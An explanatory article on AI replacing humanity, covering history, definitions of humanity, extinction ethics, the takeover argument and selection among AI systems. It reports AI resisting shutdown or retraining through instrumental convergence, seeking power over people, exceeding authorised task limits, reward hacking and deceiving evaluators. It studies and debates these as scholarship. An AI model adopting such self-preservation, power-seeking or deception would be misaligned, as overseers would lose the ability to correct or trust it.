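# Whether advanced AI could replace humanity, and whether people could consent to it

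## What it would mean for AI to replace humanity

The replacement of humanity by artificial intelligence (AI) is a hypothetical outcome in which machines take over humans' dominant position on Earth. Many people who take the possibility seriously regard it as a danger. Others hold that AI ought to succeed humanity, or that people should welcome it if it does, a view called successionism. Another question is whether people could consent to their own replacement, and whether some could consent on behalf of the rest.

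"Replacement" can refer to very different futures. People might survive but no longer hold power, die out, or gradually change into another kind of being. Much of the disagreement about whether replacement is likely, or bad, arises because people have different futures in mind.

### Early history of the idea

Samuel Butler, later a novelist, wrote about machines succeeding humanity in a letter published under the pseudonym "Cellarius" on 13 June 1863 in the Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand. In the letter, *Darwin among the Machines*, he asked what sort of creature would be man's "next successor in the supremacy of the earth", and answered that people were building it themselves. He suggested that human use does for machines what natural selection does for animals and plants. He expected machines to domesticate people as people had domesticated horses and dogs. People would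 probably live better as a result, because the machines would need them to feed and repair them and to build new ones. Butler allowed that this dependence might end if machines ever came to reproduce by themselves. He closed by calling for people to destroy every machine, and added that if they found this impossible they were already "absolutely acquiescent in our bondage". It is unclear how seriously he meant any of this.

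The letter became the chapter "Book of the Machines" in Butler's dystopian novel *Erewhon* (1872), as Osborne notes in *In New Zealand, the young Samuel Butler suggests the Darwinian rise*. The mathematician Alan Turing had *Erewhon* in mind when he wrote *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk for the BBC radio discussion programme *The '51 Society*. He observed that thinking machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by conversing with each other, so that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control".

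In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. He thought that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early, and that it would be the last invention people need make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

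Writers today distinguish two levels of ability where Good had one. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all of it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who did much to establish the second term, distinguishes a system that does what a human intellect does, but much faster, from one that is at least as fast and vastly smarter in quality. Andrea Sauchelli, in *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks*, stresses that these definitions concern performance alone. Intelligence, in this usage, is roughly the capacity to achieve ends by choosing suitable means. A superintelligence could therefore lack consciousness and be very good at pursuing ends that are terrible for people. Replacement does not strictly require superintelligence, since less capable systems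 could also do great harm or gain great influence if enough depended on them.

### Disempowerment, extinction and transformation

In disempowerment, the outcome Butler described, humans survive but permanently lose the ability to decide how the world goes. Suppose that over forty years governments, banks and courts hand their decisions to AI systems, one office at a time, because the systems do the work better and more cheaply. Each handover is sensible on its own. At the end people are healthy and prosperous and still hold elections, but no minister can follow the reasoning behind the budget and nobody knows how to run the power grid without the machines, so a vote to take the decisions back would change nothing. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, describe this route in general terms, explaining that formal authority can persist after effective influence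 has gone. They count the loss as permanent only if there is no realistic way left to restore human influence. Heavy dependence on machines or a temporary delegation of power does not meet that test alone.

Extinction means that no members of *Homo sapiens* remain. For example, an AI system that treats people as an obstacle to some goal might release several engineered diseases at once, disable hospitals and food distribution, and continue until the last survivors on remote islands are dead. Many such stories include little detail about that final stage. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that human populations are widely dispersed and do not all depend on the same infrastructure. A catastrophe could kill billions without causing extinction, so anyone who predicts extinction has to explain what happens to the survivors.

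In transformation, humans become another kind of being through enhancement, merging with machines or uploading. Uploading transfers a mind from a brain to a computer that emulates the brain's processes. If it worked, it would preserve the person's memories, skills, values and consciousness. If uploading became safe and cheap, the old and the sick might do it first, then nearly everyone, and a century later the last biological human might die of old age. This would involve no attack and perhaps no loss of power. Whether the people who uploaded had died in the process would depend on what a person is.

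These outcomes can overlap, since extinction would also end human influence, but they need separate arguments. If institutions will come to depend on AI, that is a reason to worry about disempowerment, but not by itself a reason to think that machines will kill anyone. Evidence that an AI system could design a lethal virus bears on extinction, but not on who would hold authority if no such attack took place. Neither point has much to do with whether people would choose to upload.

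Sienicki and Sienicki make a related point with some elementary probability. Let *C* be a civilisation-scale catastrophe in which AI plays a causal part, and let *E* be the event that humanity reaches a permanent bad end. Then

P(*E*) = P(*E* and *C*) + P(*E* and not *C*).

The second term covers the quiet cases, such as gradual and permanent disempowerment. A forecaster who multiplies the chance of a disaster by the chance of failing to recover from it calculates only the first term, and in effect assumes that the second is zero. Sienicki and Sienicki put no numbers into the formula. Their *E* also includes a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, which need not be replacement, because machines that failed along with the power grid would not be dominant.

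### What the word "humanity" covers

Most people would say that human extinction would be bad, but they do not all mean the same thing by "human". Humanity in the narrow sense is the species *Homo sapiens*, while the broad sense also includes any successors that count as its descendants, even machines. Bostrom uses a broad sense when he defines humanity as "Earth-originating intelligent life". Greaves and MacAskill (2021) also use a broad sense in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, where they argue that effects on the far future are the most important feature of what people do today. In a footnote, they use "human" to mean *Homo sapiens* and any descendants of at least comparable moral status, even if those descendants are non-biological or belong to another species.

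That footnote matters a great deal because Greaves and MacAskill base their argument on the number of future lives. For a civilisation spread across the Milky Way, they cite an estimate of 10³⁶ lives without digital minds and 10⁴⁵ with them, a billion times as many. In the larger scenario, practically all the "humans" whose future is at stake are digital minds.

Two people can sign the same statement against human extinction and want opposite things. Suppose conscious machines outlive the last person and carry on with science, music and friendship. A signatory who used "humanity" in a broad sense that could include such machines may think humanity has survived, while one who meant the species will think the extinction they both opposed has happened.

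Even the broad definitions differ. Greaves and MacAskill require comparable moral status, which a machine civilisation with no inner life would arguably lack. Bostrom's phrase, taken literally, requires only intelligence and an earthly origin, so if a machine killed every human being, it would count as a surviving part of humanity, and humanity would not be extinct. Bostrom could still call the event an existential catastrophe, because he also applies that term to the permanent and drastic loss of potential for desirable development.

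Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, in *‘Humanity’*, defends a definition of humanity that excludes machines but is not purely biological. She first argues that the survival of the species is not enough for humanity to survive. In one of her cases, a catastrophe leaves perhaps one man and one woman, who can feed themselves but can never rebuild the population. In another, a virus removes everyone's ability to reason, so complex language, art and science stop while the bodies live on. In a third, every human life is wretched. *Homo sapiens* survives in all of these cases, yet she suspects most people would say humanity was over.

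Each of these cases involves the loss of something humans do or enjoy. If humanity were defined only by its abilities, achievements and flourishing, it could continue with no humans in it, because uploads or conscious AI could have all of those. Finneron-Burns concludes instead that humanity is "human bodies with reason, culture, and flourishing", and that it would be no better for intelligent life to continue without humans than for humans to go extinct. She draws on the philosopher Bernard Williams to explain why the bodies matter. Which species reasons and makes music may not matter from the point of view of the cosmos, but it can still matter to human beings, who feel a kinship with their own kind.

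Under her definition, the engineered diseases and the universal uploading would both end humanity. The disempowered society is harder to classify. Its members reason, have a culture and live comfortably, but whether they flourish depends on whether a flourishing life requires some say over their shared future.

Sauchelli finds the appeal to kinship unpersuasive. People feel attached to their own kind, but he thinks they would need a sufficiently strong reason why the attachment should matter before it could properly guide a choice between policies. The objection has some force where the choice is between human beings and machines with equally rich lives, which is where Finneron-Burns needs having a human body to matter. It has less force against the rest of her definition, since the appeal of reason, culture and flourishing does not depend on kinship.

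### Whether an AI could be one of us

Sauchelli asks what kind of thing each of us is, rather than what is valuable about humanity. He then asks whether a machine could be the same kind of thing.

According to animalism, each of us is a biological organism of the species *Homo sapiens* and persists as long as that organism's internal organisation remains continuous enough. On this view, a non-biological AI cannot be one of us. Sauchelli considers a relaxed version that includes future biological species properly related to ours, since few people would regard ordinary evolution into a new species as a disaster. This version still excludes machines. It also implies that if people survived some environmental ruin by gradually replacing their bodies with artificial parts, keeping only their brains or nervous systems, they would have gone extinct. Many writers on existential risk would dislike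 that conclusion.

The psychological approach holds that each of us is a mind or self, which survives through the continuity of such things as memory, character, intention and consciousness. Its supporters appeal to imagined brain transplants. If your brain were moved to another body and your mental life went with it, many people would say that you had changed bodies. Whether an AI could be one of us then depends on what minds require. If consciousness needs living tissue, ordinary computers are excluded. If functionalism is true, and a mental state depends on the role it plays whatever it is made of, a machine with the right sort of mental life might belong to the same kind as human beings. In that case, if the machine outlived the last *Homo sapiens*, not all of us would be extinct, though Sauchelli adds that a violent takeover could still be a catastrophe. He doubts that the relevant kind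 of consciousness is possible in digital form, and notes that an AI could deserve moral recognition without being one of us, as some animals do.

Belonging to the same kind as humans is different from surviving as an individual. If uploading works, an upload continues the mental life of a particular person. Even if functionalism made a newly built AI "one of us", it would not continue anyone's mental life, so no one alive today would survive in it. A person offered such an AI as if it were an upload would be offered much less.

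### Going extinct and being extinct

The philosopher Émile Torres distinguishes going extinct, the process or event of dying out, from being extinct, the condition that follows. The difference is roughly like that between dying and being dead. Someone may dread the pain of dying but be indifferent to being dead. Torres classifies people's ethical views of extinction by their attitudes to going extinct and to being extinct.

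On equivalence views, human extinction is bad only to the extent that the process causes suffering or cuts lives short, so extinction would not be bad if it happened because everyone freely decided to have no children.

On further-loss views, being extinct is bad in addition to any harm involved in going extinct, because it prevents future happiness, discovery, art and much else, so even a painless and entirely voluntary end would be a very great loss.

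Pro-extinctionists believe it would be better for humanity to go extinct than to continue existing, for instance because human life contains so much suffering or because people do so much damage to other living things. Most of them condemn killing, but want humanity to end by people choosing not to have children.

Hardly anyone in the three camps would therefore defend an AI that murdered everyone, but they disagree about gentler cases. If an AI persuaded everybody by honest argument to remain childless, and the species died out over 120 years, an equivalence theorist would have no complaint, a further-loss theorist would call it a tragedy, and a pro-extinctionist would be pleased. The definition of "humanity" also matters. A further-loss theorist who counts conscious machines as humanity's descendants may see little further loss if they replace us, even if the deaths of eight billion people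 along the way were dreadful. The definition makes no difference to an equivalence theorist, because the deaths and the suffering are the same under either one.

### Value, permission and authority

A sound argument that the world would be better with machines in humanity's place would establish that replacement would be good, but would leave open whether anyone may bring it about and who has the authority to decide. Philosophers mark part of this difference by calling claims about the value of outcomes axiological and claims about what people ought to do deontic. Greaves and MacAskill accordingly argue separately for an axiological and a deontic version of their thesis.

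It is easy to confuse whether AI successors would live better lives with whether replacing humanity would be permissible. Finneron-Burns cites Derek Shiller, who argued in 2017 that if artificial beings would live significantly better lives than humans, "we should engineer the extinction of the human race" and give the resources to them. One can agree that their lives would be better and still reject the conclusion, for example on the ground that people have a claim not to be sacrificed to make room for happier successors. Similarly, an engineer may be right that a reservoir would do more good than the village now in the valley, but it does not follow that flooding the village is permissible or, if it is, that the engineer is entitled to order it.

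Consent bears mainly on permission and authority. If a competent patient understands an operation, could refuse it, and freely agrees to it, her agreement allows the surgeon to do what would otherwise be an assault, but it doesn't make the operation a good idea. Legitimacy is distinct from both permission and merit. A decision is legitimate when the people subject to it have reason to accept it as rightly made, whether or not they like the result, so an election can make a bad policy legitimate. If a company went ahead with replacing humanity without asking anyone, its decision would be illegitimate even if it had correctly judged replacement to be best for the world.

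## The argument that more capable AI would take control from humans

Turing expected machines to take control at some stage, but his reasons were brief. Later writers have developed the idea into an argument with four premises:

1. AI systems will become far more capable than people.
2. Greater capability will bring greater power.
3. Some of these systems will have aims that conflict with human aims.
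4. People will be unable to stop them.

If all four are true, AI systems will end up deciding how the world goes, whether or not anybody chose that.

*AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2025) uses two premises, that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that if they do, they will destroy humanity. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's version, which Thorstad (2026) criticises in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, has six. Two of them are that there will be strong incentives to build powerful systems that pursue goals, and that aligned systems will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy. A system is aligned, roughly, if it has the goals that people want it to have.

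### Whether AI will become far more capable than people

Some of the most direct evidence comes from METR, which measures how well AI systems carry out long tasks on their own. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then gives the same tasks to AI models. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, at which the model succeeds half the time. METR (2026) estimated that the horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023, or grown roughly sevenfold each year.

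That estimate depends heavily on the choice of tasks. On METR's previous set, the doubling time over the same period was 165 days, or growth of four to five times a year. The new set raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55% and lowered that for one version of GPT-4 by 57%. By May 2026 the best models had also reached the limit of what the tasks could measure, and METR warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable. A 50% success rate would be unacceptable in many jobs, and software tasks with checkable answers are a poor proxy for running a ministry or winning a war.

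A different test has run into the same difficulty. The forum post *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts the time horizon of OpenAI's model at probably 15 to 40 minutes on tasks it must do without writing out any intermediate reasoning. The estimate can't be more precise because the model solves nearly everything in the test set. The same authors had earlier predicted, from data up to April 2026, that such horizons could pass seven minutes by 2028 and reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Progress has been faster than they predicted, but these results don't show how far it will go.

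Cappelen and his co-authors think AI could become far more capable, because AI that matches people at AI research could set off the feedback that Good described. Anthropic and OpenAI now publish measures of how much of their own AI research their systems do. But the companies are measuring their own products, and AI could do more of the work without speeding up discoveries if computing power, slow experiments or human judgement limits the pace of research.

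Sceptics reply that intelligence may not be one quantity that can keep rising. It includes abilities such as learning, reasoning and creativity, and improvements in each might never add up to general superiority over people. Others doubt that training larger language models can produce the ability to plan, or expect developers to run short of human writing to train them on. The growth in time horizons is evidence against the doubt about planning, at least for software, because a task that takes a person many hours usually requires planning.

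The argument also doesn't need a single scale of intelligence. It only requires that AI systems, individually or in large numbers, exceed people at the things that bring power. Cappelen and colleagues point out that millions of systems with roughly human ability could be dangerous if they ran large parts of the economy and controlled weapons.

### Whether capability brings power

An old objection is that intelligence is not the same as power. The cleverest people seldom rule countries, and brilliance alone does not free a prisoner. Power requires money, machinery, weapons or people who will obey. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore reject the simple inference that more capable AI is more dangerous. For a system acting on its own, they consider, besides its capability, its autonomy, its access, whether it can keep operating, how well it can plan and how weak the safeguards are.

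This objection is strong for a system confined to a laboratory but weaker for systems in wide use, because people give those systems access themselves. For example, a company that wants to automate its purchasing department has to let the AI system spend money, because a system that can only recommend payments is less useful.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a more dramatic route to power that some writers expect. Whoever first automates AI research would pull further ahead at an increasing rate. The leader could then develop new weapons, defences against nuclear missiles, and cyberattacks that disable an enemy's ability to retaliate. This would give it a "decisive strategic advantage", which some writers liken to that of the conquistadors over the Aztecs. This view assumes that people keep control of the AI, so the winner is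 a state or a company. It supports the takeover argument only if the AI escapes that control.

The AI scientist Yann LeCun disagrees, in an interview that Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) analyse in *Why They Disagree*. He argues that breakthroughs spread quickly through the industry, so nobody gains a lasting lead, and that countermeasures have always followed new technology. He also argues that an AI system trying to manipulate you would have to get past your own AI assistant, which would be at least as clever. If LeCun is right, a sudden takeover by one system is unlikely, but people's safety would depend on the aims of the AI systems protecting them.

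### Whether its aims would conflict with ours

According to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, a highly intelligent machine would not necessarily see that harming people is wrong. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) summarizes the thesis as "essentially any level of intelligence is compatible with any type of goal". An intelligent system uses its intelligence to reach its goals, and may never conclude that they are pointless.

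Orthogonality shows only that bad goals are possible. Instrumental convergence, the claim that certain means are useful for almost any end, is the reason to expect conflict even if an AI system's only final goal is harmless, such as proving mathematical theorems.

1. If somebody switches it off, it will prove no more theorems, so it has a reason to keep running.
2. If somebody changes its goal to playing chess, it will prove fewer theorems, so it has a reason to protect its present goal.
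3. With more computers and electricity it could prove more theorems, so it has a reason to acquire them.
4. With better methods of reasoning it could prove more still, so it has a reason to improve itself.
5. People can switch it off or retrain it, and they want the electricity for other things, so it has a reason to reduce their power to interfere.

Nothing in these steps depends on theorems. One could substitute curing cancer or making paperclips.

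The steps also answer the objection that AI has not evolved drives such as a fear of death or an enjoyment of dominating others. The theorem prover needs a goal and a tendency to choose actions by how well they serve that goal, but it doesn't need a survival instinct. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, notes that language models on their own don't fit this description well, but that developers can build them into agents that take an objective, plan how to reach it and carry out the plan. Developers have a financial incentive to build such agents because they could substitute for human labour.

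Several researchers have tried to prove that power-seeking is the default. Thorstad examines one such result, which Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. A simple example of the idea is an agent that can either shut down, which leads to one outcome, or enter a room from which it can reach nine others. If we know nothing about the agent's preferences, its favourite outcome is equally likely to be any of the ten, so there is a nine in ten chance that the favourite is reachable from the room and the agent does best by not shutting down. Turner and colleagues prove a more general version. Roughly, if one position offers a copy of all the options available from another, and perhaps more, the first is at least as powerful as the second under most ways of assigning rewards to outcomes.

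Thorstad replies with a thought experiment in which the designers replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave and where it can only do things like count sheep. Dreamland contains the most options, so by the same reasoning most agents would go there and stay. If the reasoning is right, the danger has an easy fix. But an intelligent agent might regard all the sheep-counting as much the same, in which case counting states is a poor way to predict what agents would do.

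Thorstad also questions what counting possible goals could show. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. One could reassign his values so that robbery ranked first, and add blackmail and murder to the options until most reassignments favoured a crime. This would not make him any more likely to rob her, because his values were not drawn at random. AI systems do not get their goals at random either. Developers train them, and what matters is how well the training works.

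Tarsney defends part of the claim. He finds a real sense in which agents with unknown goals tend to prefer more power, meaning the ability to bring about a wider range of outcomes and probabilities. But he proves that no measure of power can both rank every pair of situations and predict which one such an agent is more likely to choose.

Suppose an agent faces ten possible outcomes and can choose either a veto or a boost. The veto rules out one outcome of its choice and leaves the other nine equally likely. The boost raises one outcome of its choice to a probability of 1/4 and leaves the others at 1/12 each. An agent that hates one outcome and is happy with the rest will choose the veto, because it makes a happy result certain, while the boost gives an 11/12 chance of one. An agent that cares about only one outcome will choose the boost, because it gives that outcome a 1/4 chance instead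 of 1/9. We can't say which option an agent will prefer without knowing how it values the outcomes.

The difficulty disappears for an agent that could gain absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, because no position could serve its goals better. Near-absolute power is nearly as attractive. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence is most informative about agents with a good chance of gaining power on that scale. It may be largely uninformative about agents in a world of many powers, where seeking more power is risky and requires sacrifices. An AI system with no hope of prevailing over humans has much less reason to try, so the premise about conflicting aims depends partly on the premise about power.

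Even an agent with a reason to seek power may have better reasons not to. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people. The argument works only if AI systems would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Showing that they would find power useful, or even seek some of it, is far from enough. Showing that they are misaligned is also far from enough, since a system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would count as misaligned.

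This is probably the most serious gap in the argument, and the known examples of misalignment do not fill it. Researchers rewarded one agent for reducing the number of unwatered tomatoes it could see, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. Another, trained to open chests with keys, collected keys and ignored the chests. Both agents were simple systems. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o, a language model, whether it would infect everybody with tumours to speed up the search for a cancer cure, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

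A good answer to a question is weaker evidence than good conduct during a long task, though, and laboratories' agents have sometimes gone beyond what their developers authorised. Training does not yet reliably keep agents within limits. Still, overstepping the limits of a task is very different from trying to rule the world.

Cappelen and colleagues also support the premise by arguing that developers will build systems that favour some people over others. Laboratories want to build AI workers that promote the success of the companies they work for, and companies often gain at one another's expense. If a system had no interest in human affairs and flew off into space, leaving everybody unharmed, the laboratories would go back to work on one that they could use.

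### Whether people could stop it

Governments could ban the research or restrict the specialised chips it requires. Cappelen and colleagues see three obstacles. There is no general agreement that AI threatens humanity, the rewards for developing it are large, and anyone who stops alone still faces the risk created by rivals. An accident might change minds, as the Hindenburg disaster ended the development of airships, but deadly technologies are not always banned, and cars remain legal although they kill over a million people a year.

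Without a ban, people would have to keep detecting and disabling dangerous systems for a very long time. Every safeguard depends on something fallible, such as a supervisor's attention or a shutdown switch, and small risks accumulate. If the chance of destruction were 0.1% a year, the chance over 1,000 years would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%.

That figure assumes a constant risk. If the risk began at 0.1% a year and halved every century, the total would never exceed about 18%. AI might help lower the risk by improving safeguards. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that the risk would fall so smoothly, because a new capability can outpace existing safeguards for a while, and developers who have a safe system tend to then build a more powerful one.

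The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy thinks permanent control of superintelligence is impossible. He compares it to building a perpetual motion machine, and to writing the most complex software ever made and keeping it free of bugs for a century or more, with no second chance after a fatal mistake. This is a good argument against any guarantee of control, but it does not show that failure is likely, since people rely on many things that nobody can guarantee.

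LeCun and Yampolskiy both regard human extinction as unacceptable. Koçak and colleagues trace their disagreement to forecasts and causal claims, such as how fast new capabilities will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure. They find the same pattern among other guests on the podcast where both men appeared. Better evidence could in principle settle such questions, though perhaps not in time.

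### The survival stories

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne describe four ways the takeover argument could fail, which they call survival stories. In a technical plateau, the science proves too hard for anyone to build extremely powerful AI. In a cultural plateau, humanity bans it. In alignment, extremely powerful systems exist, but their goals do not lead them to destroy humanity. In oversight, some systems do have destructive goals, but people reliably detect and disable them.

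On this model humanity is destroyed only if all four stories fail. Write *T*, *C*, *A* and *O* for the success of each story in the order above, and read the vertical bar as "given". Then

P(destruction) = P(not *T*) × P(not *C* | not *T*) × P(not *A* | not *T*, not *C*) × P(not *O* | not *T*, not *C*, not *A*).

If each story has a 50% chance of success once the earlier ones have failed, the chance of destruction is 0.5⁴, or about 6%. If each has only a 10% chance, it is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne work through five sets of estimates:

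| Chance that the story succeeds, if the earlier ones fail | Strong optimist | Moderate optimist | Pessimist | Alignment fan | Cultural plateau fan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | 90% | 50% | 10% | 10% | 5% |
| Cultural plateau | 90% | 50% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Alignment | 90% | 50% | 10% | 50% | 20% |
| Oversight | 90% | 50% | 10% | 40% | 10% |
| **Chance of destruction** | 0.01% | 6.25% | 65.61% | 21.6% | 47.88% |

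The strong optimist is nine times as confident as the pessimist in each story, but their estimates of the chance of destruction differ by a factor of 6,561. A low estimate requires confidence about something in particular. For example, someone who gives the two plateaus a combined chance of 50% can put the chance of destruction at 5% or less only if they are at least 90% confident that alignment or oversight will work.

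The stories' chances of failure can be multiplied even if the stories are not independent, but each must be the chance of failure given that the earlier stories have failed. It is easy to use the story's overall chance of failure by mistake. Suppose that AI is either easy or hard to make safe, with an even chance of each, and that every story has a 90% chance of success if it is easy and a 10% chance if it is hard. Each story then has a 50% chance overall, and multiplying the four failures on that basis gives a 6% chance that all of them fail. The correct answer is about 33%, the average of 0.01% in the easy case and 65.61% in the hard case. It is higher because each failure makes the hard case more likely, and with it the failure of the next story.

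Oversight that succeeds in the short run can also make a cultural plateau less likely. Cappelen and colleagues imagine a safety technology that stops an AI system from destroying a small city. Because nothing terrible happens, nobody bans further development, and a later system gets past the technology and destroys humanity.

The result also depends on the number of stories. If somebody assigned an even chance to each of Carlsmith's six premises, they would get 0.5⁶, or 1.6%, instead of 6%, though nothing about the world would have changed. Even chances that only express ignorance give different answers depending on how many parts the argument is divided into, so the estimates are only as good as the reasons behind them. The calculation is useful for showing which beliefs a person's confidence rests on.

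### Whether trade would be cheaper than conflict

AI systems might want what people have and still not fight for it, because war destroys resources and may end in defeat, while trade can benefit both sides. Suppose some contested resources are worth 100, and an AI system has a 60% chance of taking them by force but would lose the equivalent of 20 by fighting. Conflict is then worth 0.6 × 100 − 20 = 40 to the system, so it does better under any secure agreement that gives it more than 40. If its chance of victory rises to 99% and its losses from fighting fall to 1, conflict is worth 98, and people can expect to keep no more than 2.

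The case for trade is therefore good when humans and AI are closely matched, and gets worse as AI becomes more capable. Humans might live comfortably and at peace on two per cent of a vast economy, but they would not be in control, because they would depend on what the more powerful AI left them.

An agreement would also have to last as the balance of power changed. *AGI Safety Literature Review* notes that an agent may want to alter its own goals so that it always honours contracts, because others would then deal with it more readily. People would need a way to check that it had done so. Cappelen and colleagues suggest treating AI systems as partners and giving them rights, arguing that trying to dominate them may provoke the conflict that people fear.

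### Why loss of control does not by itself imply extinction

Even if all four premises are true and people lose control, it is unclear what they would have lost. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition, losing control of an AI system differs from losing control of what people care about, such as the food supply. Engineers might be unable to correct an AI system while everyone still had enough to eat, and AI could disrupt the food supply without any AI system gaining control of it.

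Chin and colleagues also summarise three kinds of disempowerment that the philosopher Adam Bales distinguishes. In domination, AI systems actively exercise power over people. In incapacitation, they undermine people's power to get the things they want. In disenfranchisement, they play the key role in deciding humanity's future, though people could still live long and pleasant lives. Cappelen and colleagues count extinction, a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices as failures to survive, but not the loss of political control alone. Their estimates, including the 6% figure, cover all three outcomes.

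To cause human extinction, an AI system would also need a motive. Tarsney mentions that it might wipe people out so that they could never threaten its power, or that pursuing its goals might use up everything, as when a system turns all the matter in the solar system into paperclips. The first motive is strongest during a struggle and fades once people can no longer resist. After that, sparing them would take only the resources they use, and the system might leave them a kind of wildlife refuge, much as people have done for gorillas. A theorem prover whose goal was to prove a million theorems could easily do without those resources. One whose goal was to prove as many as possible would have a reason to take them too, unless it also gave some weight to human lives.

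The system would also need the means to reach a scattered population and defeat every attempt to intervene, adapt and recover. Sienicki and Sienicki insist that evidence for one of these steps is not evidence for the rest. If the chance of losing control were 30%, and the chance of extinction after that were 20%, the chance of extinction by this route would be 6%. Machines could also gain control gradually as people came to depend on them, without a struggle and without any AI system needing to kill anyone.

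## Displacement through competition and dependence

People would gradually lose their place if employers, customers and governments each kept choosing AI systems over human beings for ordinary reasons such as price. Some writers ask what kind of AI systems this competition would produce. Others ask what would happen to people once the institutions they live under no longer depended on them.

### Natural selection among AI systems

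Butler compared machines with evolving species only loosely. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, makes the comparison more exact. He borrows three conditions from the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin, which together are enough for natural selection to occur in any population, living or not:

1. Variation: the members differ from one another.
2. Retention: later members resemble earlier ones.
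3. Differential fitness: some variants spread faster than others.

AI systems could easily meet all three. An army and an advertising firm want different agents, so there will be many kinds. Developers build new systems by modifying old ones, reusing training data or imitating a rival's design, so traits carry over even though AI systems don't reproduce as animals do. Companies copy the systems that work and sell, and abandon the rest. Systems that redesigned themselves might also go through many generations in an afternoon.

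Hendrycks expects the AIs that win this competition to be selfish, meaning that their behavior will spread their own design at the expense of others, whether or not they intend it. Suppose one firm tells its agent never to break the law, and another tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent can do everything the first can, and can also commit fraud when it is unlikely to be caught. If the fraud is profitable, the second firm grows and other firms copy its agent. Similarly, a company will hesitate to switch off an agent that its daily work depends on, so that agent is more likely to last.

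Hendrycks doubts that the reasons animals help one another would protect people from AI. Reciprocity requires each side to have something to offer, and people would have little to offer machines far more capable than themselves. Relatives help each other because they share genes, but AI systems would have much more in common with each other than with people.

### Whether competition favours obedience

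Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but point out that dog breeding meets them too. Breeders who refuse to breed from dogs that bite end up with gentle dogs. Selection tends to produce selfish animals in the wild, where nobody decides which ones reproduce. So far, AI systems are more like the dogs. GPT-5 exists because people at OpenAI decided to build and release it, not because GPT-4 copied itself and beat its rivals.

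Some people have bred dogs to fight, and an army might select AI systems for how well they kill. Boudry and Friederich therefore don't treat "domesticated" as a synonym for "safe". They also agree that Hendrycks would be right about AI systems that had "gone feral", copying themselves and competing for resources without human supervision.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) is more optimistic. It argues that people select AI for usefulness, which should make it submissive and, if anything, sycophantic. Even the pressure towards flattery may be limited. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants rated how useful and enjoyable their conversations with a chatbot were. The ratings showed no demand for more flattery than the standard version gave.

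But customers can only select for what they notice, so an AI system that only seems useful may sell as well as one that is useful. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) includes a model in which real capability and deceiving evaluators contribute separately to a system's success, and the two contributions are added together. Selection then pushes both as high as they can go. This result follows almost directly from the assumption that deception increases success, which might be false if developers are good at catching it. Boudry and Friederich add that natural selection could build up selfishness only if selfishness increased over many generations without developers ever selecting effectively against it.

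*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) tested how AI agents would evolve in two simulated markets. Each run began with 20 agents that used the same language model and differed only in their written instructions. In each of 25 rounds, every agent did the same sum with five-digit numbers and earned 100 units for answering. One market fined agents 500 units for a wrong answer. The other had no fine but charged them one unit for every token, or fragment of text, that they produced. The experimenters replaced each bankrupt agent with a new one, whose instructions were a variation on those of a highly profitable survivor.

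Accuracy started at 37% in both markets, then rose to 94% in the one where mistakes were expensive and fell to 10% in the one where text was expensive. At first, the average agent in the second market wrote 309 tokens and lost 209 units a round, which would use up its starting balance of 1,000 in five rounds. Agents that wrote less survived longer, but the model needs to write out its working to get such sums right. Accuracy did not fall in a control group with no payments, so the rewriting alone does not explain the drop. The agents knew nothing about the payments, so they could not have been scheming.

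Nobody set out to make the agents inaccurate, so this result is a problem for anyone who trusts a market to produce the AI that people want. But the buyers in the experiment kept paying for wrong answers, which real customers would eventually stop doing, and being bad at arithmetic does not bring an AI closer to taking power.

The customers' preferences might change too. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) models a population in which some people are willing to cooperate if others do. These people value an AI that commits them to moral behaviour, but the commitment lets selfish people exploit them and do better materially. If the preferences that bring the most material success spread, fewer people in the next generation will want moral AI.

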